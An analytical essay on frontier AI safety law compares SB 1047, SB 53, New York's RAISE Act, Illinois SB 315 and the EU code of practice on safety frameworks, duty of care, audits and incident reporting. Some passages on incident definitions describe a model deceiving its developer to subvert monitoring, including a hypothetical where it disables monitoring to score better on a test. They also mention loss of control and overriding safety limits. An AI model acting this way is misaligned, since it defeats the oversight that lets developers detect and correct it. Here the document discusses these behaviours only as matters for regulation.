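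Liability after the event is a limited remedy for harms this large, because a company can't pay more than it owns and compensation can't undo deaths. Anthropic observed that developers who doubted the risks could decline to guard against them "at their own peril", but the public would share that peril. The final bill dealt with this partly by keeping the bar on release and the attorney general's power to seek a court order before any harm occurred.

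Anthropic (2024), which would have had to comply with the bill, wrote to the governor on August 21 that the amended version was about halfway between its own proposal and the original. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. It welcomed the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its protocol, and warned that transparency alone could let companies announce very weak practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. This is the case for attaching a duty of care to a list of subjects.

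Some of Anthropic's concerns remained. Auditors would have to check compliance with every requirement in the relevant section, including the open-ended ones about reasonable care, and might neglect the core safety questions if the state managed the audits badly. The attorney general could still seek orders before any harm had occurred. (Brookings overlooked this when it wrote that the state could sue only after harm had occurred or become imminent.)

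### Was the duty too vague?

Opponents complained about vagueness from the start. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, called the incident-reporting rules vague and objected that developers might be liable for uses they couldn't control. The Senate Judiciary Committee, which was broadly sympathetic to the bill, conceded in April that the language was "arguably overly vague", partly because the word "reasonable" appeared in so many definitions and standards.

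In a letter four days after the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added clarity but still saw substantial problems with the bill's basic design. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. Others thought the legislature had conceded too much. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, complained in Tech Policy Press that lobbyists had greatly weakened the bill.

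Supporters replied that the duty wasn't new. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the bill, developers were already liable under ordinary tort law if they failed to take reasonable care, and SB 1047 made that duty clearer. California's Civil Code does make people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care". This is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness, because without the bill a developer would still owe a duty of reasonable care but wouldn't have the four considerations to help it work out what the duty required.

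The comparison with negligence law is a weaker answer to the complaint that the bill added new burdens, because negligence law mostly compensates people after an injury, whereas SB 1047 let the attorney general act earlier. Opponents and supporters also disagreed about who should be held responsible when someone uses a model to commit a crime. CalChamber wanted liability to rest with the user who intended the harm.

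Anthropic disagreed, giving the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Nobody would hold the laptop's manufacturer responsible, because it had no realistic way to prevent the misuse. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so in Anthropic's view it has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. SB 1047 reflected this view by covering harms that a model "materially enabled". A critic could understand what "reasonable care" means and still object to covering those harms.

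### Why the governor vetoed it

Governor Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large system's basic functions. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence that could keep pace with the technology.

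Newsom's veto message doesn't argue that developers would tick boxes, though its phrase "false sense of security" might suggest that. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. He didn't criticize the duty of reasonable care or the bill's use of protocols as evidence.

Newsom's objection to the threshold had some merit. A state agency could have updated the bill's computing-power threshold but not its $100 million cost requirement, so a dangerous model costing less than that would have stayed outside the bill unless the legislature acted. Its developer would still have owed the ordinary duty of care. SB 53 later dropped the liability for harm, although Newsom had not criticized it, and kept the threshold of 10^26 operations that he had criticized. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes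 of SB 1047* reports that Wiener summed up the new approach as "No liability."

### Would comparing protocols have raised standards?

The comparison with other developers' protocols is the hardest of the four considerations to assess. It could have encouraged developers to match their competitors' best protocols, or helped careless developers defend themselves by pointing out that the rest of the industry was equally careless.

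In the drafts that contained the exemption, a developer could claim it if its model scored lower on the relevant performance tests than another exempt model and was no more capable overall. But the claim could be unreasonable if the developer had ignored a risk that another developer of a comparable model had already identified. The final bill compared developers' protocols instead, and that comparison could count for or against a developer.

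Suppose all five frontier developers run only the quick hacking test, even though the thorough test is well worth its extra cost. If one of them causes a disaster, it can argue that its protocol was comparable to the others. That helps it a little, but the quality of its protocol still counts against it. A court could find the developer careless even though it did what the rest of the industry did, much as in ordinary negligence law, where custom does not settle what reasonable care is.

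If one of the five companies adopts the thorough test and says so publicly, the other four can no longer easily claim that the test is impractical. Their protocols are also inferior to a competitor's, which can strengthen the case against them. If all five are careless, their shared practice doesn't give any of them a complete defense. The comparison is therefore more likely to raise standards than to lower them.

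Much depends on which protocols a court uses for the comparison, which the bill didn't specify. If experts rated protocols out of 100, a developer's protocol might get 60 and those of its four competitors 40, 40, 40 and 90. The developer would be above its competitors' average of 52.5 but far below the best of them. Anthropic's July proposal would have measured protocols against best practices, which is more demanding.

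SB 1047 would also have given developers a reason to keep their promises modest. They would have had to follow their protocols as written, so each added commitment was another they could break. They would also have had to publish those protocols, so a handful of companies could have read each other's and settled on similar, undemanding ones without any agreement.

The published copies would have been of limited use to injured people who wanted to make the comparison themselves. Developers could remove trade secrets and details that might endanger public safety, and these probably include much of what distinguishes a good test from a poor one. The attorney general would have been better placed to make the comparison, with the power to demand the full versions from every covered developer.

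The comparison would probably have raised standards somewhat as long as at least one developer stayed clearly ahead of the rest. It would have been least useful if competition had led all the developers to relax their protocols at once. A court would then have had to judge a protocol without a better one to compare it with, and many of the experts who could explain what was missing would have worked for the same few companies.

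## What do the state laws in force list, and what do they leave open?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that contain the same ten-item safeguard list. Only California's SB 53 is already in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

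These laws are closer to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024 than to SB 1047, but none of them includes Anthropic's proposal that developers share liability when a poor protocol helps cause a catastrophe.

### Ten subjects

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each of these subjects:

| Subject | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| 1. National and international standards and industry-consensus best practices | Which to adopt, and how fully |
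| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Where they lie and how to test for them |
| 3. Mitigations | Which safeguards a test result calls for |
| 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | Who reviews, and what would stop a release |
| 5. Assessment by third parties | Whom to use, when, and with how much access |
| 6. Updates to the framework | What triggers one, and when a changed model needs a new report |
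| 7. Security of unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it) | How capable an attacker to defend against |
| 8. Critical safety incidents | How to find them and respond |
| 9. Internal governance | Who makes sure that staff follow the framework |
| 10. Risks from the developer's own use of its models | How to assess them, including the risk that a model gets around oversight |

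The act doesn't prescribe an answer in any row. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative hearing analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explained that developers only had to say "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. If "whether" is the correct reading, a developer could write that it doesn't use outside assessors.

Developers choose their own thresholds, and a model's performance against them largely determines which mitigations they apply. Suppose one company sets its hacking threshold at a model that gives real help to an amateur, and another sets it at a model that can shut down a power grid unaided. If a model crossed only the first threshold, the second company could release it without extra safeguards and still comply with its framework. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*,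 notes that neither state requires any specific test, so it is unclear how much testing a developer must do.

The measures SB 53 does require mostly concern information. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. For a smaller company, the report covers basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. This strengthens the fifth subject, the use of outside evaluators, because a large developer whose framework promises to consult them "where appropriate" must still disclose at each release whether it did.

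Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries.

### How a description becomes binding

California's act requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The act leaves standards and methods to the company but requires it to follow what it wrote, as Singer and Phillips-Robins explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025).

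Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates SB 53 no higher than "partial" on any of ten principles of AI governance. It concludes that the act provides only "disclosure of intentions". That understates a company's duty to follow its own framework. If the framework promises 200 hours of expert hacking tests and the company stops after 120, it has broken the law, even if 120 hours would have satisfied any reasonable expert.

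The attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. An earlier draft allowed $10 million. The act has no rule for counting violations, so a company that skips the same promised test on five models may have committed one violation or five.

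Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. The clause also doesn't let the attorney general ask a court to stop a release, which SB 1047 would have allowed.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the act provides no systematic way to find out whether a developer has broken a promise, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. The act does, however, bar developers from retaliating against employees who report violations to the attorney general, if their work concerns critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for complaints and monthly updates on what happened to a complaint. The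 legislature removed protection for contractors when it narrowed the bill.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model it has already released. The act's own text contains no such duty, but a company must withdraw or restrict such a model if its framework promises to do so. Under SB 53, each developer therefore decides how strong its duty to act on a known danger will be.

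### What SB 53 leaves of the duty of care

SB 53 doesn't require developers to take reasonable care, but it doesn't excuse them from doing so either. The legislature found that safety depends partly on "due care", which should be "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This resembles the test in negligence law that weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the loss it would prevent, so that a larger possible loss justifies a more expensive precaution. A finding doesn't create a duty, so the attorney general couldn't fine a developer merely for ignoring it. But the finding would weaken a developer's argument in court that the legislature meant the framework to be the whole of its responsibility.

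The savings clause, section 5(c) in AGORA's copy, has more legal force. It makes three points:

- The act's duties are additional to duties under other law.
- Nobody may read the act as relieving anyone of those other duties.
- The act doesn't limit rights or remedies under existing law.

A developer therefore can't have a negligence claim dismissed just because it complied with SB 53. The clause keeps SB 53 from being a complete safe harbor or a ceiling on other state law, and nothing else in the act creates a presumption of care. The clause doesn't settle how much weight a jury should give compliance as evidence. It also can't stop Congress from displacing state law, and section 5 states that SB 53 would give way to a conflicting federal statute.

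The act also encourages developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices. This shows that the drafters didn't regard the required contents of a report as the most a developer should publish. But the provision applies only to transparency reports, not to safeguards, and nobody can enforce it.

SB 53 twice uses the phrase "deemed in compliance", which could sound like a safe harbor. The first use is about the format of the transparency report. A developer that includes the report's contents in a larger document, such as a system card (the technical description companies often publish with a new model), doesn't have to publish them separately.

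The second case is about duplicate reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is about as strict as California's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead. Doing so satisfies California's reporting section, but a developer that breaks the federal rule violates SB 53. Neither provision concerns negligence.

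SB 53 is therefore a minimum standard. It leaves the general duty of care unchanged and mainly adds evidence that plaintiffs can use. Suppose a developer's framework promises only the quick hacking test, criminals use its model to attack a hospital, and the patients sue. The patients can show the jury the framework, the published summary of the test and perhaps a whistleblower's report, but they still have to prove that a reasonable developer would have run the thorough test. SB 1047 would also have left that question open, but it would have let the attorney general sue over the lack of care. Under SB 53, the attorney general has no case if the developer ran the test it promised and described it honestly.

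### Why vague promises are safer

SB 53 penalizes a company for breaching its framework, but not for writing a weak one. A cautious lawyer will therefore prefer a promise of "testing that we consider appropriate" to a promise of 200 hours of testing, because the vaguer promise is hard to break.

The fines alone don't make this incentive very strong. Suppose a large developer makes 40 checkable promises, has a 5 percent chance of breaking each one in a given year, and faces a 25 percent chance that the attorney general will discover a breach and win the maximum penalty of $1 million. Each promise costs the developer $12,500 a year in expected fines (0.05 × 0.25 × $1 million), and all 40 cost $500,000. That is less than 0.1 percent of its yearly revenue, since the penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

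Other drawbacks probably matter more. A proven breach brings bad publicity and gives injured people evidence to show a jury. A precise promise might also delay a valuable release by a month. A careful company could still decide to write down less than it does, because SB 53 does not penalize skipping a precaution left out of the framework. Published frameworks would then understate what the best developers do, and other companies would have less to learn from.

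Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that nothing in SB 53 prevents a company from writing that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. That probably goes too far. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the attorney general could argue that a refusal to do any of this is not a protocol. The act also directs courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. This argument would work against an outright refusal, but much less well against a framework of vague paragraphs that each describe some process.

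Several provisions discourage vague frameworks. Because companies must publish their frameworks, researchers, journalists and customers can compare them, and a company with a vague one might look worse than its competitors. This works best if most competitors' frameworks are specific. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

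Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year but only have to update them "as appropriate". If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Replacing "200 hours" with "appropriate testing" would therefore require a public explanation. The act sets no standard for that explanation, and no official has to accept it. The wording also seems to let a company drop a promise up to 30 days before announcing the change.

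The duty to justify changes inadvertently gives companies a reason to start with a vague framework, since they must explain every retreat from a precise one but never have to explain why the first version was vague. The major developers had less freedom to start vague because they had published voluntary frameworks before the act took effect, and anyone could compare the old text with the new.

The ban on misleading statements stops companies from combining a vague framework with confident claims elsewhere. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A company that promises "appropriate testing", spends 20 hours on it and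 tells customers that its tests are exhaustive could face a penalty for what it told customers. The ban doesn't help if the company says nothing about how thorough its tests are.

The incentive is therefore strongest for a company that has made few public commitments and makes few public claims. A company that markets itself on safety also has something to lose by staying silent.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

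The duty to report incidents depends less on the developer's own wording, but it covers only a narrow set of events. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

1. unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result
2. harm that occurs because a catastrophic risk has materialized
3. loss of control of a frontier model, if this kills or physically injures anyone
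4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The second and fourth kinds depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

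If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft. It also doesn't have to report an attack in which its AI agents break into a bank's computers without human oversight and do $300 million of damage, unless somebody is injured or the model also deceived the developer in the way the fourth item describes.

A single injury can be enough if the developer lost control of the model. The boiler explosion in the earlier example might therefore qualify, even though it is far below the $1 billion threshold. But the act doesn't define "loss of control", and the developer could argue that a model that overrides a pressure limit is merely malfunctioning.

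The fourth item is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. Before reporting, it leaves the developer to decide whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk and whether it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it. If testers set up a situation to see whether a model would disable its monitoring, and it did, the deception is excluded. If they were testing a model's hacking skills and it disabled the monitoring to get a better score, the deception probably isn't excluded, because they had designed the evaluation to elicit something else.

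Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered more incidents, but lawmakers narrowed some categories to those that actually result in harm, according to the committee's analysis. Singer and Phillips-Robins call the result a high bar and warn that governments may learn too little to prevent later harms. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill, lists nearly the same four items but doesn't require death or injury, so theft of the weights or any loss of control would count.

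California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. New York and Illinois use the same definition of an incident but allow only 72 hours for ordinary reports, and the period can start earlier. In Illinois it starts when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If engineers found strong signs of an incident on March 1 and confirmed it on March 20, the Illinois report would be due by March 4. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on March 20 and had until April 4.

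### New York before and after the amendment

The RAISE Act was much stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces that version, which barred large developers from releasing a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of damage. It also required them to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before release and to write a protocol describing "reasonable protections" that, if they worked, would appropriately reduce the risk.

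A vague or weak protocol could have violated this version. If a developer had promised only the quick hacking test and then run it, the attorney general could have argued that a reasonable protocol required more. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The attorney general could also have asked a court to intervene before anyone was harmed.

Governor Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers. She signed those changes on March 27, 2026, in a second bill called a chapter amendment, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original text and replaced it with one that closely follows SB 53. It removed the bar on unreasonably risky releases and the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place.

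Under the new wording in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects. Gluck thinks the difference between "approaches" and "handles" may have no practical effect, though "handles" might suggest a slightly greater expectation that the developer does something. The words "in detail" seem more useful, because a bland paragraph about third-party assessment arguably describes an approach but is harder to defend as a detailed description. They would at least give the attorney general some text to rely on.

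New York also has a new office, funded by developers, to administer the act within its Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. It could, for example, explain what "in detail" means and require developers to send it their frameworks. This partly addresses the lack of supervision in California, where the Department of Technology may only recommend that the legislature change the definitions of the models and companies covered. But New York's office has no express power to decide that a safeguard is inadequate or to delay a release.

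The amendment widened the act in a few respects. It lowered the required number of deaths or serious injuries from at least 100 to more than 50. Under the original act, harm inflicted by another person, such as a terrorist using the model, counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm. The amended act requires only a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the harm. These changes matter less than they would have in the original act because they now mostly determine what a developer has to write about and report, not what it may release.

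New York's legislators kept the savings clause and added a finding about due care that closely follows California's. The amendment therefore removed the state's power to enforce care before a disaster but left an injured person's right to sue for negligence afterwards.

### What Illinois auditors will check

Illinois Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies annual independent audits as the main way the law goes further than California's and New York's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* otherwise lists the same ten subjects as California's law and keeps its word "approaches".

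| | California | New York as passed | New York as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the protocol | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "Reasonable protections" and detailed testing procedures | How it "handles" ten subjects, "in detail" | How it "approaches" ten subjects |
| Bar on releases with unreasonable risk | No | Yes | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
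| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | $1 million each | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Private right to sue for a violation | No general provision | Act creates none | Act creates none | Act creates none |
| Savings clause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety and may read the unredacted documents. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it and send a copy to the state.

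In the audit "of compliance", the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the section on frameworks, describe any material deviations, and recommend better ways of ensuring compliance. Suppose the only test a developer promises in its framework is the quick hacking test, which misses a dangerous skill 70 percent of the time. If the developer ran that test on every model, the auditor can report substantial compliance. The act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the test was good enough.

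It does require a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to make the company follow its framework. An auditor could report, for example, that the head of safety had no authority to delay a release. That finding would be important, but it would concern the company's ability to follow its framework, not the framework's quality.

California considered a similar arrangement and dropped it. The committee's earlier analysis, *SB 53*, describes annual audits that would have checked, from 2030, whether developers complied with their own protocols. Those auditors would not have had to judge whether the protocols were adequate either.

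Audits could make frameworks either more or less precise. An auditor can't easily verify "appropriate testing" and may press the company to define the term. But the company might remove precise promises to make a clean report more likely. The effect will depend largely on whether auditors treat a vague paragraph as failing to describe the subject at all, which would make it a compliance issue.

Illinois also has a broader "deemed in compliance" clause than California. If the state designates a federal law or guidance document with substantially equivalent incident reporting and audits, a developer that follows it counts as complying with the whole Illinois act, not just the reporting section. Even so, the savings clause preserves duties under other law, so this would not defeat a negligence claim. (SB 3444, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would treat developers as meeting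 its main safety duty if they agreed to be bound by the EU code's safety requirements.)

The New York and Illinois acts state that they create no private right of action, so an injured person can't sue a developer simply for breaking either act. Their savings clauses preserve any negligence claim. SB 53 has no such statement about private suits. Only the attorney general can seek its penalties, and the only private lawsuit it expressly provides for is one by a whistleblower. The New York act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. None of the three acts specifies how much weight a court should give a developer's compliance or violation when an injured person sues.

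Davis Wright Tremaine expects the three laws to work as a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. A company will probably write one framework for all three states. From 2028, that framework will have to be detailed enough for New York and ready for an audit in Illinois. These stricter requirements could also make the framework less vague for readers in California, but no state will require anyone to decide before a release whether the safeguards are good enough.

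## How does the EU code relate to the duties in the AI Act?

The European Union has put open-ended duties in a statute, the AI Act, and a detailed safeguard list in a voluntary code. The Act applies directly in every member state. Its Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that their advanced capabilities could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

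According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a company that provides such a model must:

- evaluate it using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks
- track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay
- ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

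These duties are standards in Kaplow's sense because they use words like "adequate". The European Commission's AI Office can therefore object that a company's test was too weak even if the company ran it as promised, which California's attorney general cannot do under SB 53.

### From an open duty to 256-bit encryption

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into ten commitments. It divides the commitments into measures and includes appendices on testing and security. The AI Office chose independent experts to write the code, including Markus Anderljung, who had co-written *From Principles to Rules*. The code's other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to a wider group of models.

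| Duty in Article 55 | Main commitments | One of the more specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | 3 | Give testers enough time, for example at least 20 business days for most risks and methods |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risk | 1 to 5, and 8 | Proceed with a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable |
| Report serious incidents | 9 | Report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that the model was involved |
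| Secure the model | 6 | Encrypt unreleased weights with at least 256-bit security |

The security duty becomes more specific in six steps:

1. Article 55 requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection".
2. Commitment 6 requires enough protection to keep the risks from theft and unauthorized access acceptable.
3. Under Measure 6.1, the company names the attackers it will defend against. They must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company.
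4. Measure 6.2 requires safeguards that stop those attackers, including the ones in Appendix 4.
5. Appendix 4.2 sets six objectives for protecting unreleased weights, such as preventing unauthorized access while they are in storage or transit.
6. To achieve that objective, the company encrypts the weights with at least 256-bit security and keeps the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that stores keys securely.

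An inspector can check the last step without deciding what "adequate" means. But a company that completes the encryption item perfectly could still violate the code if an employee could easily copy the decrypted weights, because the company would not have met its security goal.

The code's appendix on testing addresses the gap between a quick hacking test and a thorough one. It requires testers to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the skills of the people who might misuse the model. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The $10,000 test in the earlier example would almost certainly fail these requirements.

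The code's incident rules are also broader than California's. A company must report stolen weights and cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody is hurt.

The code's rule on when a company may proceed with a model resembles the ban on risky releases that New York removed from its law. But under the code, each company sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify the criteria, allow a safety margin, and explain its decision in a report to the AI Office, though it can proceed without waiting for the office to agree.

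### What following the code proves

Article 55 allows developers to "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Following one gives a developer a "presumption of conformity" with the duties it covers. The code's objectives state that adherence to the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A developer that follows neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

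| What the developer follows | Position under the Act | Closest of the five legal effects |
|---|---|---|
| The code | May use it to demonstrate compliance, but not conclusively | Evidence |
| A harmonised standard, once one exists | The authorities presume compliance with the duties it covers | Rebuttable presumption |
| Neither | Must show that its own methods are adequate | None, because it has no list to rely on |

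All three positions concern compliance with the Act, not an injured person's claim. None is a safe harbor or a ceiling.

Suppose a company that signed the code completes every test in it, and the AI Office then discovers that the model gives criminals a kind of help that none of the tests covered. The company can cite its adherence to the code as evidence that it assessed the risk properly, but the AI Office can still conclude that it didn't. If the company had followed a harmonised standard covering that risk, the AI Office would have to presume that the company had complied unless it found grounds to decide otherwise.

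In practice, the code may count for more than ordinary evidence. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm summary, reports that the Commission will focus its enforcement against signatories on whether they adhere to the code. The Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. A signatory can therefore expect officials to ask more often whether it followed the code than whether the code was enough to meet the Act's duties.

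The code may also affect companies that haven't signed it. According to the European Commission, they have to send the AI Office reports on how they intend to comply with the Act. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. A company that hasn't signed must comply with the Act but doesn't have to follow the chapters. But if officials judge every company by the chapters, the code will work almost like a binding list, as the government study did in Kaplow's example.

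### How the drafters tried to prevent box-ticking

The code's most important protection against box-ticking is probably its definition of "appropriate", a word that appears in many of the measures. A safeguard is appropriate only if it is "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. A safety filter that is easy to bypass is therefore not appropriate, even though the code lists filters as an example of a safeguard.

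Recital (a), one of the chapter's introductory principles, adds that appropriate measures will often have to meet at least the state of the art, though a company can use something less advanced if that is enough to rule out the risk conclusively. The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as best, and the state of the art goes beyond that. This helps with a problem that SB 1047 left partly open, where all five frontier developers run only the quick hacking test and each cites the others to justify it. Under the code, they couldn't defend the quick test as state of the art if researchers elsewhere had published a better one.

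Several other provisions make it harder to satisfy the wording without serving its purpose:

- Signatories must interpret every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.
- "Including" introduces a minimum set of items, so a company can't treat the items after it as complete.
- Tests must include open-ended exploration for unexpected behavior.
- Reports to the AI Office must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering ones.

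Companies must also look beyond the four dangers that the code always requires them to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code's appendices mention major accidents and the ability to control physical systems, so a developer might have to consider the pressure overrides from the boiler example. A fault that makes one boiler explode probably isn't a systemic risk, but the same fault in a model that runs thousands of factories could be.

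To keep the list from going out of date, signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think a framework is no longer adequate. A near miss at another company with a similar model could be sufficient grounds. The reassessment must cover both whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework is adequate. Auditors in Illinois don't have to judge adequacy. However, the company does the European reassessment itself, which is the weakness of the arrangement.

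### How much discretion is left?

The code gives companies more discretion on some subjects than on others, roughly as Schuett and colleagues recommended. Incident reports have exact deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Security safeguards are specific, but a company can replace one with an alternative that achieves the same objective. For making the model itself safer, the code lists eight kinds of safeguard as examples, such as filtering training data or limiting who can use the model, and leaves the choice to the company.

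The code lets a company replace a listed security safeguard, but the company must justify the substitute to the AI Office, which costs money. Suppose a substitute for the encryption rule would save €200,000 over its lifetime. Justifying it costs €150,000, and there is a 10 percent chance of a dispute that costs €1 million. The expected cost is €250,000, more than the saving, so the company will keep the listed safeguard even if the substitute is slightly better.

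Flexible wording also makes the code harder to enforce. To show that a test fell short of the state of the art, the AI Office has to know what the state of the art is, and the companies hold much of that knowledge. The AI Office could become as cautious as the British accounting regulator that McBarnet studied.

Some provisions leave room for creative compliance. A company may go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no qualified ones. It could meet this condition by offering such poor terms that nobody suitable applies. It would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, but it would make that decision itself.

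Measure 8.1 is the most exposed to box-ticking. It requires a company to define who is responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking its handling of systemic risk. The measure is "presumed to be fulfilled" if the company assigns these four responsibilities in specified ways, as appropriate for its risks. For example, a board committee could oversee the work and a chief risk officer could monitor it. This is a small rebuttable presumption inside the code, and a company benefits from it by setting up the kind of visible structure that Edelman studied. An organization chart does not show whether anyone listens to the chief risk officer or whether that officer can stop a release.

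The drafters guarded against this with separate measures on resources and on a healthy risk culture, neither of which has a presumption. But companies wanted more detail about the structure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets all three measures but concentrates on 8.1, which needed the most clarification, and ends with a detailed checklist for that measure. The checklist should help companies that want to assign responsibilities properly. It also shows how an open-ended duty can become more detailed in stages, as Article 55 led to a commitment, the commitment to a measure, and the measure to a checklist.

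### Too prescriptive or too weak?

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. His second point has some basis, since the Act requires developers to assess systemic risks but doesn't mention, for example, outside evaluators or board committees. However, the code can't add to the duties of a company that hasn't signed it, and Meta may show that it complies with the Act in another way. His complaint about uncertainty is harder to answer, because the code's terms "appropriate" and "state of the art" are deliberately vague, and the Act's wording, which applies to companies that use other methods, is even vaguer.

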